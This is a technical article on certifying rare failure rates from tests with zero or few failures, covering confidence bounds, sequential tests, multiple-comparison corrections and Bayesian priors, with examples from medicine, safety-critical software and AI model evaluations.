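# Certifying rare failure rates from finite testing: frequentist, Bayesian and severity-based methods

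## What a test record without failures can and cannot mean

Certifying a rare failure rate means concluding, from a limited number of tests, that a system will fail in use no more often than a stated limit. This is hard when the tests turn up no failures, or almost none. That happens when a drug trial ends without any cases of a feared side effect, or when the software for an aircraft or a reactor's shutdown system passes every test. Developers of AI models now face the same problem when they run thousands of test prompts before a release and none produces anything harmful. The theory comes mostly from statistics and from the engineering of safety-critical software.

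The simplest estimate of a failure rate divides the number of failures by the number of tests. With no failures, the estimate is zero after ten tests or ten million, so it ignores the amount of testing, which should matter. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

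### Failure rates, tests and use

The failure rate, p, is the probability that the system fails on one randomly chosen use. What counts as one use varies. In *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) count each emergency as one use of a plant's shutdown system and each whole mission as one use of an aircraft's software. For an AI model, one use may be a single prompt and its answer, or a long session in which the model calls tools and edits files.

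The choice of unit can change a failure rate enormously. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a requirement that a system have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If its program reads ten inputs a second, it reads 360,000 during the mission, so the required failure rate per input is about 2.8 in a million billion.

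Butler and Finelli argue that software has a failure rate because its inputs arrive at random, which makes its failures random too. The software itself does not wear out, and a conventional program is either right or wrong on any given input. A language model adds a second source of chance because it normally samples its answers, so it can fail on a prompt it has previously handled well. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore gives each prompt its own failure probability. The model's failure rate is then the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often users send each prompt.

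Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this decision as a function that marks every output 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure rate is incomplete without its scoring rule, because a stricter judge who flags borderline answers produces a higher rate from the same model (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*).

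A system's failure rate also depends on its environment. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs the system receives in real use, each with its frequency, and the test distribution is the mix it receives in testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that engineers speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment; the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Test results are direct evidence about the failure rate under the test distribution. To apply them to real use, an assessor needs either matching distributions or an argument that links the two.

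Tests are independent if, given the failure rate, knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. The rate must be given because anyone who does not know it will reasonably grow more hopeful with every pass. Tests are not independent when they have more in common than the rate. For example, fifty paraphrases of one prompt are likely to pass or fail together. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a model a hundred attacks, basing each on the reply to the last, and the whole campaign counts as one trial.

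### The probability of a clean record

A clean record is a series of n tests with no failure observed. Its probability follows in two steps. A single test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply, so all n tests pass with probability

(1 − p)^n.

For small p there is a handier form. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 and so on, with ever smaller terms. Multiplying by n gives −np − np²/2 and so on, and where np² is tiny only the first term counts. Hence

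(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

The approximation is very accurate at these rates. When p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000, the exact value is 0.36786 and the approximate value is 0.36788.

In the short form, the chance of a clean record depends only on np, the expected number of failures during the test. The chance is about 5% when three failures are expected, about 37% when one is expected, and 99% when the expected number is 0.01.

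Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests of an AI model, sees no failures, and expects people to use the model 100 million times after release. Suppose also, generously, that the test inputs come from the deployment distribution and that the judge never misses a failure. The table shows what different failure rates would mean for this model.

| Failure rate | Chance of a clean record in 10,000 tests | Failures expected in 100 million uses | Chance of at least one failure in use |
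|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 10,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.0% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.999% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

A model that fails once in a thousand uses (the top row) would almost never pass the test. But a model that fails once in a million uses passes 99% of the time, and then fails about 100 times in use (usually between 80 and 120). This can happen even when the test works properly, because the test is 10,000 times smaller than the use that follows. A model expected to fail 100 times in use is expected to fail only 0.01 times during testing. The test has at least a 95% chance of catching a model only if the model is bad enough to fail about 30,000 times or more after release.

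Bertolino and Strigini call the ratio of the length of operation to the amount of testing the deciding factor, and two of their three examples show how much the length of operation can vary. A nuclear plant's protection system might face 60 demands in 30 years, and at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 it has a 94% chance of meeting all of them. A critical system in a car model that sells a million units would be used on three billion trips in ten years. Even at one failure in a billion trips, a rate a million times lower than the reactor's, the chance of no failures across all those trips is only 5%.

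Real AI deployments lie at the car's end of the scale or beyond it. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day (Digital Trends, *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*). At that volume, the 100 million uses in the example take about an hour, and a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day. The product has grown since then, and OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users as of July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

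Aviation has fewer uses but a much stricter target. In its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, asks that failures that would normally destroy the aircraft have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about one in ten, counting only one of the many critical systems on board.

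### Two meanings of "free of a rare failure"

A developer who announces that a model is free of some rare failure could mean that the failure rate is below a stated positive number, such as 1 in 1,000 (the bounded claim), or that it is exactly zero (the absence claim). The absence claim implies every bounded claim, but a bounded claim doesn't imply absence, because a rate below the stated number could still be above zero.

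A clean record of 10,000 tests is strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because at any higher rate, or at that rate exactly, all the tests would pass at most 0.005% of the time. No such argument supports the claim that the rate is zero. If that claim is false, the rate could be any positive number, including 1 in 100 million, and at that rate 10,000 tests would almost certainly still find no failures. More testing does not solve this, because for any number of tests n, a system with a failure rate of 0.01/n would still pass all of them 99% of the time. A single genuine failure, however, is enough to refute the claim that the rate is zero.

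According to Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, safety engineers hold that prior testing can show that the rate of unsafe failures is below some bound, but that the complete absence of dangerous faults is difficult to demonstrate.

One advantage of the harder claim, that a program has no faults, is that it does not weaken with use. At any failure rate p above zero, the chance of surviving T uses is (1 − p)^T, which falls towards zero as T grows. A program with no faults survives any number of uses, so an assessor who is justifiably 90% sure that there are none can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail. Bertolino and Strigini also found this claim closer to how practitioners thought. In their experience, the people who built or approved life-critical software saw an extra round of verification as a way to raise the chance that no dangerous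 defect remained, rather than to lower an upper limit on a failure rate.

Evidence that failures are absent has to come largely from sources other than a count of passes, such as formal proofs or the track record of a development method. Bertolino and Strigini thought claims of absence plausible for very simple programs and for narrow kinds of failure that a proof can exclude. Large language models fit neither description well. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with a small but non-zero probability of producing a harmful answer, including some that the model refuses nearly every time. A tester who tries such a prompt once will probably record a pass.

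Recent methods for AI testing therefore aim for bounded claims. Li and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding when to stop testing. At that point, it certifies that the probability that the next use will show a kind of failure not yet seen is below a chosen threshold, which can be very small but must be above zero. A bound is also "not a measurement", as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts it, since the true rate could lie anywhere below it.

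### Five statistical terms

Statisticians use several methods to answer different questions about a failure-free test record, and much confusion comes from mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the failure rate were p. (The "p" in "p-value" has nothing to do with the failure rate.) For a record without failures, it is (1 − p)^n. In the example, the p-value for a supposed rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.00005, which is ample reason to reject that rate. For a rate of 1 in a million it is 0.99, which is no reason to reject that rate. The p-value is often misread as the probability of the failure rate given the results.

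A confidence level describes how reliable a method is over many repetitions. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, a 95% upper confidence bound would fall below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. After n tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 in the example.

Most people start by asking how probable the various failure rates are. The prior gives those probabilities before the test, and the posterior gives them afterwards. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying each rate's prior probability by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescaling so that the total is one. For example, an assessor might think that the model's failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, with equal probability. The clean record has a probability of 0.368 at the first rate and 0.990 at the second, so the posterior probability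 of the worse rate is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.990), or 27%, down from 50%.

A Bayes factor is the probability of the results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. In the assessor's case it is 0.990 / 0.368, or about 2.7 in favour of the better rate. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If a hypothesis covers a range of rates, the calculation averages the probability of the results over the prior within that range. A hypothesis that fixes the rate at a single value, such as zero, is a point null. In the example, the Bayes factor for a rate of exactly zero against a rate of 1 in a million is 1 / 0.990, or about 1.01, so an assessor who began with even odds between the two would end with a probability of 50.3% for zero.

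Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach because it gives the probability of an event, such as a failure in the next thousand hours, whereas a confidence bound concerns only a parameter. They added that for failure-free testing the choice often matters less than one might think, because the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor has extremely strong prior beliefs.

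## Upper confidence bounds from zero or a few failures

### The rule of three

A clean record counts heavily against high failure rates and hardly at all against very low ones, so a tester has to draw a line somewhere between them. The usual convention rejects every rate at which a clean record would have a probability of 5% or less. The line falls at the rate that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact 95% upper confidence bound:

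p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Approximating (1 − p)^n by e^(−np) gives np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article presented this to doctors as the "rule of three". The rule's bound is slightly too high when n is small (15% instead of 14% after 20 tests), but after 10,000 tests it differs from the exact bound by less than 0.2% of the exact bound.

At other confidence levels, the 3 in the 3/n bound becomes 2.3 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper bound is 3.7/n.

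In the running example, the exact bound is 0.0002995, which allows just under 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder. None recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. Kaur calculates the same bound for AI safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest benchmark in Kaur's review, it is 0.14%, or 1 in 701.

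The upper bound is a poor estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, which make organs visible on scans. An established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The bound for the new agent is 1.8%, or 12 times the old agent's known risk, but it is that high only because so few patients have received the new agent.

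Using the bound as a cautious estimate can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that figure in Bayes' rule gives her a less than 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with 100% if the false-positive rate is estimated as zero. The bound makes the danger look smaller because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be a false alarm.

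Adding upper bounds together compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose three components each pass 10,000 tests. Their 95% upper bounds, each about 3 in 10,000, add up to 9 in 10,000, but if every component failed at its bound, the chance of seeing no failures in any of the three would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

### Bounds after one or more failures

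Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. After k failures, the tester rejects every rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5% or less. For one failure, this means adding two probabilities. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. The chance of exactly one is np(1 − p)^(n−1), because any of the n tests could be the one that fails. When p is small, setting the sum to 5% gives

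e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, where m = np.

The solution is m = 4.74, so the bound is about 4.7/n. For two failures, the bracket gains the term m²/2, and the bound is about 6.3/n. The table applies the method to 10,000 tests.

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Upper bound (95%) | Failures in 100 million uses, by simple estimate | Failures in 100 million uses, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0 | 30,000 |
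| 1 | 4.7/n | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 20,000 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 50,000 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 100,000 | 170,000 |

A single failure therefore raises the bound by a little over half. The ratio of the bound to the simple estimate falls from almost five after one failure to 1.7 after ten.

Many published evaluations instead use the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures in n tests. If p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval contains only zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives this as one reason to avoid the method for small evaluations of language models. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (Jovanovic and Zalenski, 1997) made the same point about medical studies with no adverse events.

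The interval shrinks to a single point when there are no failures because it uses the observed rate both as the estimate and to calculate the margin of error. It also assumes that the number of failures follows a bell curve, which is badly wrong when a test is likely to produce only zero, one or two. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses on average, 10,000 tests will produce no failures 37% of the time. In those cases, the nominal 95% interval contains only zero and misses the true rate.

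The method's upper limit is still too low after one failure. With one failure in 10,000 tests, its one-sided 95% limit is 2.6 in 10,000, which is lower than the exact bound after no failures.

### Certification as a one-sided test

A certifier starts from the hypothesis that the system's failure rate is at or above a stated limit. The certifier rejects it only if results at least as good as those observed would have a probability of 5% or less at that limit. The test is one-sided because only rates that are too high matter. It leads to the same decisions as checking whether the 95% upper confidence bound is at or below the limit.

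In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) apply this approach to claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. A "failure" here is a trial in which the model succeeds at the dangerous task.

The table gives the number of tests a certifier needs. The last row shows how often a good system, with a true failure rate one tenth of the limit, would pass.

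| Limit | No failures allowed, 95% | One allowed, 95% | Two allowed, 95% | No failures allowed, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| Chance that the good system passes | 74% | 92% | 97% | 63% |

The number of tests needed depends largely on the failure-rate limit. At one test a second, certifying a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 50 minutes, 1 in a million takes five weeks, and 1 in a billion takes 95 years. Certifying 1 in a billion would also require more prompts than ChatGPT received in a day in July 2025. For a looser limit of 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies controllers trained by reinforcement learning, needs only about 45 failure-free runs at 90% confidence.

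A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest tests, but it rejects a quarter of systems whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit. Allowing one failure takes 58% more tests and cuts the share rejected to 8%. The number of tests needed rises steeply for systems close to the limit. If failures keep appearing at half the limit, certifying a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10,500 tests.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few trials to support the limits their policy claims implied. Kaur's figures similarly imply that a model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would have about a 12% chance of completing the largest benchmark in the review without a harmful answer.

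### The meaning of 95%

A 95% confidence level means that if the testing were repeated many times, the upper bound would be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. The bound varies with the test results, while the true failure rate stays fixed.

The bound has at most a 5% chance of being below the true failure rate. With 10,000 tests, the lowest bound the method can produce is 2.995 in 10,000, so the bound is never too low for a system whose failure rate is lower than that. It is too low most often, just under 5% of the time, for systems with rates slightly above 2.995 in 10,000, because they occasionally pass every test.

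A probability for the failure rate itself requires a prior, so a 95% confidence bound alone does not imply a 95% probability that the rate is below it. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), a course for particle physicists, lists a version of this misreading among its examples of confused statements. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed this approach to testing, gave up on knowing whether each separate hypothesis was true and looked instead for rules that would ensure that "in the long-run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong" (1933, quoted in the textbook chapter *Error control*).

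Suppose a certifier tests 1,000 models, each 2,995 times, and every model has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. About 50 of them will pass with no failures, and all 50 certificates will be wrong. If instead 100 of the models never fail, about 145 will pass, and 31% of the certificates will be wrong. In both cases, the method meets its guarantee of wrongly certifying no more than 5% of the bad models. The share of wrong certificates depends on how many of the tested models are bad, which the certifier cannot learn from a single model's test results.

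*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) uses simulations to test methods that decide which of a language model's answers to accept without further checking. Such a method issues a certificate only when it can guarantee a low error rate among the accepted answers, and otherwise abstains. In simulations where the true error rate was known, the standard method issued a wrong certificate in at most 0.3% of all runs, far below the 10% its guarantee permitted. In one setting, however, it issued certificates in only 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, although most missed the target only narrowly.

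### Stopping when the results look good

The numbers of tests in the table above hold only if the tester chooses one plan in advance. Suppose a developer aims for 2,995 clean tests but sees one failure. The developer then continues to 4,742 tests, the number for one failure, and to 6,294 if there is a second. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test. The first extension raises its total chance of passing to 7.6%, and the second to 9.4%. With unlimited extensions, it will eventually pass. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only for a number of tests fixed beforehand. The guarantee can fail when the results influence when to stop.

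Restarting the count after each failure is just as unsafe. If the developer's fixes do nothing and the system still fails once in 1,000 uses, getting a run of 2,995 passes will take about 19,000 tests on average. About 19 of those tests will fail, and a report that covers only the final run will omit them.

Checking the results during testing does not by itself invalidate the bound. For example, a developer who will certify after 2,995 passes and give up at the first failure can check after every test.

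Sequential tests allow more freedom because they are designed for repeated looks at the results. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two failure rates, for example 1 in 1,000 (too high) and 1 in 10,000 (good). The tester keeps a running score, starting at 1, of how many times more probable the results are at the good rate than at the high one. Each pass multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. The tester certifies the system when the score reaches 20. The full test also has a lower limit, at which the tester stops without certifying the system.

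If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair or unfavourable game. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The risk of a false certificate therefore stays at or below 5%, however often the tester checks the results and whenever the tester stops.

In this example, certification takes 3,327 tests if none fail, 5,885 if one fails and 8,443 if two fail. That is 11%, 24% and 34% more than fixed plans require, but the tester does not have to decide in advance how many failures to allow.

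Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a test of this kind can give the same guarantees as a fixed plan with up to 40% fewer tests on average when the dangerous capability is absent. This reduction is relative to a fixed plan that allows some failures. For example, a plan that allows one failure always takes 4,742 tests, whereas the sequential test certifies a system that never fails after 3,327, which is 30% fewer. No valid method can certify a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence with fewer than 2,995 clean tests, because a system that fails at exactly that rate would pass more than 5% of the time.

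A confidence sequence gives an updated bound after every test, with at most a 5% chance that any of these bounds is ever wrong. Some versions are far too loose for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that allows for as much random variation as a coin toss. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it gives a bound of 1.8%, about 60 times the exact bound, and it would need about 3.4 million such tests to certify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

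### Many kinds of failure

Suppose an AI developer tests for 100 dangerous capabilities, with a separate set of 2,995 tests for each. The developer makes a single claim, that all 100 rates are below 1 in 1,000, and makes it only if no set produces a failure. A 5% error rate per set is then strict enough to keep the chance of making a false claim to at most 5%. If the claim is false, at least one capability has a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that this capability passes all its own tests is at most 5%.

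A developer who certifies whichever capabilities happen to pass risks issuing false certificates. If all 100 failure rates were exactly 1 in 1,000, about five test sets would still show no failures, and the chance of at least one false certificate would be 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of claims. With 100 claims, each is allowed only 0.05%, so the bound rises from 3/n to 7.6/n and each capability needs about 7,600 tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide a correction, based on R. J. Simes's work, that sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/100, the next with twice that, and so on up to 5% for the largest. This correction is less strict, but it relies on assumptions about how the results for different capabilities are related.

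Corrections also matter when one set of tests can reveal many kinds of failure. If some kinds appear, the developer can fix them, but will want to know how common the others might be. Colombi and colleagues study the highest failure rate among the kinds that have not appeared. For M possible kinds and a permitted error α, the Bonferroni bound is

ln(M/α)/n.

With 10,000 tests and α = 5%, the bound is 7.6 in 10,000 for 100 kinds and 12.2 in 10,000 for 10,000 kinds. Increasing the number of kinds a hundredfold raises the bound by only 60%, so a rough guess at M is often good enough.

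Counting only the kinds that have not appeared breaks the guarantee, because the same tests then decide both which kinds to count and how rare they must be. Colombi and colleagues found a valid way to use the test results, which replaces M with a number that is typically much smaller when many kinds have already appeared. They also proved that, with K kinds unseen, no valid method can in general give bounds of a smaller order than ln(K/α)/n.

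If the number of possible kinds is unlimited, no useful bound can depend on n alone. For example, if a system has 100,000 kinds of failure, each with a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one kind has never appeared after 10,000 tests is about 99%, so a bound below 1 in 1,000 would nearly always be wrong. But an average test of this system would show 100 different failures, which a tester would almost certainly notice. Colombi and colleagues therefore base their bound on the average number of kinds per test. Their bound shrinks roughly as (ln n − ln ln n)/n, and they proved that no valid method can improve on this order.

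Even if every unseen kind of failure is rare, their combined rate may not be low. A thousand unseen kinds with a rate of 1 in 100,000 each could together affect 1 use in 100. The stopping procedure of Li and colleagues limits this combined rate. I. J. Good's classic 1953 estimate of it divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If no test fails, this estimate is zero, like the simple estimate of the failure rate.

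Li and colleagues use the gambling argument to derive a bound on the total that stays valid however often the developer looks at the data. The developer can count a failure as new only if existing fixes would not have dealt with it, which suits teams that repair problems as they find them. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the bound was tighter than one based on Good's estimate, even though that one was valid for only a single look.

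### Why the bound never reaches zero

When n tests produce no failures, the confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 3/n. The lower limit of zero is not evidence that failures never occur. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a trivial bound, because the method gives it whenever no harmful output appears, and raising it above zero would require an enormous number of samples if harm is rare.

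After n tests without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is above zero for any finite n. No method can give a smaller upper bound at the same confidence. If one did, a system with a failure rate between the two bounds would pass all n tests more than 5% of the time, and each time the smaller bound would be below the true rate, so the method would not achieve 95% confidence. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, accordingly accepts a bounded claim after a run without failures, but never an absence claim.

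Accepting less confidence lowers the upper bound, but the bound reaches zero only at 0% confidence. After n tests with no failures, it is 0.69/n at 50% confidence and 0.01/n at 1%.

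## Posterior failure rates when no failure has been seen

A developer deciding whether to release a system may want to know the probability that its failure rate is below a limit, or that its next million uses will all succeed. A confidence bound does not give these probabilities. The simplest kind of prior for calculating them is spread smoothly over all rates between 0 and 1, so that no single rate, including zero, has positive probability.

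### Updating a Beta prior

Assessors usually pick a prior from the Beta family. The curve of a Beta(a, b) prior has a height at each rate p proportional to

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1),

where the assessor chooses a and b, both above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies this height by the probability of the results, which is (1 − p)^n for a clean record. That adds n to the second exponent and changes nothing else, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n). If r of the n tests fail, it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

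Winkler and colleagues treat a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* failures and *b* passes. The average failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*) before testing and *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*) after *n* tests with no failures.

They used such a prior for the false-positive rate of the screening test that flagged Smith's newborn daughter. After consulting medical experts, they chose Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 1 in 1,000. Updating it on the 13,000 earlier babies with correct negative results gave Beta(1, 13,999), which has a mean of 1 in 14,000. With that mean as the false-positive rate, the daughter's chance of having the disorder was 5.3%, almost three times the answer from the rule of three.

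### The uniform and Jeffreys priors

An assessor with no such information often uses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which has the same height at every rate. After n clean tests, the posterior probability that the rate is above some value x is

(1 − x)^(n+1).

With a uniform prior and no failures in n tests, the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^(n+1). The p-value for the rate x is (1 − x)^n, so the 95% limit from the uniform prior equals the 95% confidence bound after one more failure-free test. In the running example, both come to 2.995 in 10,000.

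Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, proved that a Bayesian with a uniform prior needs exactly one fewer test than a frequentist, however many failures occur. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 99%, the Bayesian needs 4,602 tests without a failure instead of 4,603, and can then give a 99% probability that the failure rate is below the limit.

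The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. It gives failure rates below 1 in 10,000 a probability of 0.64%, compared with 0.01% under the uniform prior. After n tests with no failures, its 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.9/n, compared with 3.0/n under the uniform prior. This limit is not a valid 95% confidence bound, because a system with a failure rate just above 1.9/n would pass all n tests about 15% of the time.

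The limit falls further as a decreases, and Winkler and colleagues show that with Beta(a, a) priors it can be made as close to zero as one likes. At a = 0, which some statisticians regard as the purest expression of ignorance, the posterior after no failures has an infinite integral, so it cannot give probabilities.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior for representing ignorance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend it for small evaluations of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals based on the standard error contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the intervals from the uniform prior did so about 95% of the time. However, their main experiment drew the true rates from the uniform prior, which guarantees that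 the Bayesian intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, so it is weaker evidence about systems that almost never fail.

### The chance that the next uses all succeed

A posterior also gives forecasts. At a known failure rate p, the next m uses all succeed with probability (1 − p)^m. As p is unknown, the forecast averages this over the posterior. Under the uniform prior, the posterior has height (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, so the average is the area under (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+m), which is

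(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For a single use, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the rule Laplace used to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. In the running example, the probability that every use succeeds is 99.99% for the next use, 99% for the next 100, 50% for the next 10,001, and about 1 in 10,000 for all 100 million uses after release.

That last figure depends almost entirely on the prior probability of failure rates so low that the tests provide little information about them. A system has a reasonable chance of surviving 100 million uses only if its failure rate is around 1 in 100 million or lower. The uniform prior gives rates below 1 in 100 million a probability of 1 in 100 million. Passing 10,000 tests rules out most of the higher rates, which raises this probability by a factor of about 10,000, to about 1 in 10,000. The Jeffreys prior gives these low rates far more probability,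 so the chance of 100 million successes is 1%, a hundred times higher.

A tester can also apply Laplace's rule to repeated runs of a single prompt. After one safe answer, the uniform prior gives a one in three chance that the next is unsafe, and after ten safe answers the chance is one in twelve. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates how often a model passes each prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it found a 90% probability that the model handled at least one prompt safely less than 2% of the time.

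Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, took up the forecasting formula after news reports blamed software for two Boeing 737 Max accidents. They asked when an unbroken run of n successes could justify certification. However large n is, the probability that all future uses succeed falls towards zero as the number of future uses grows. They expect experimental scientists to resist this result. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, attributes the problem to the smooth prior, which gives zero probability to the claim that no failure will ever occur. Avoiding the problem requires a prior that gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

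### As long again

For a system that runs continuously, the equivalent of a failure rate per use is a rate λ per hour. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of t₀ hours without one is e^(−λt₀). Littlewood and Strigini use a Gamma(a, b) prior, whose height is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ). After t₀ hours with x failures, it becomes Gamma(a + x, b + t₀), so a again works like a count of failures and b like a number of hours. After a clean record, the chance of surviving another t hours is

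((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they give every λ equal weight by setting a to 1 and letting b shrink to zero. The formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), which equals one half when t equals t₀. An observer who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should therefore give even odds that it will run for as long again. To give even odds that the system will survive another billion hours, this observer would need to see it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure.

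Could a better-informed observer manage with less? Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have at least an even chance of running for a million hours and has so far passed a test of 1,000. The observer with no prior knowledge gives it a 0.1% chance. To reach 50%, the values of a and b must satisfy

((b + 1,000)/(b + 1,001,000))^a = ½.

One solution is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before the test began, an observer with that prior gave the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. With another solution, a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, that chance was 49.9%. The paper concludes that anyone who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that the system has a good chance of surviving a million hours must have believed it before the test.

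This is slightly too strong. With a = 0.1003 and b = 1, the same test raises the chance of surviving a million hours from 25% to 50%. Under any prior, the chance of surviving another million hours after passing the test equals the prior chance of surviving all 1,001,000 hours divided by the prior chance of surviving the first 1,000. The observer who began at 46% gave the system a 92% chance of passing, so they learned little when it passed, while the one who began at 25% gave it only a 50% chance. To go from 1% to 50%, an observer would have to begin almost certain that the system would fail within six weeks, yet think that if it didn't, it had an even chance of lasting another century. That prior needs as much justification as a confident one.

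### What one failure does

If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the posterior under the uniform prior becomes Beta(2, 10,000). The average failure rate rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000, and the 95% limit rises from 3.0/n to 4.7/n.

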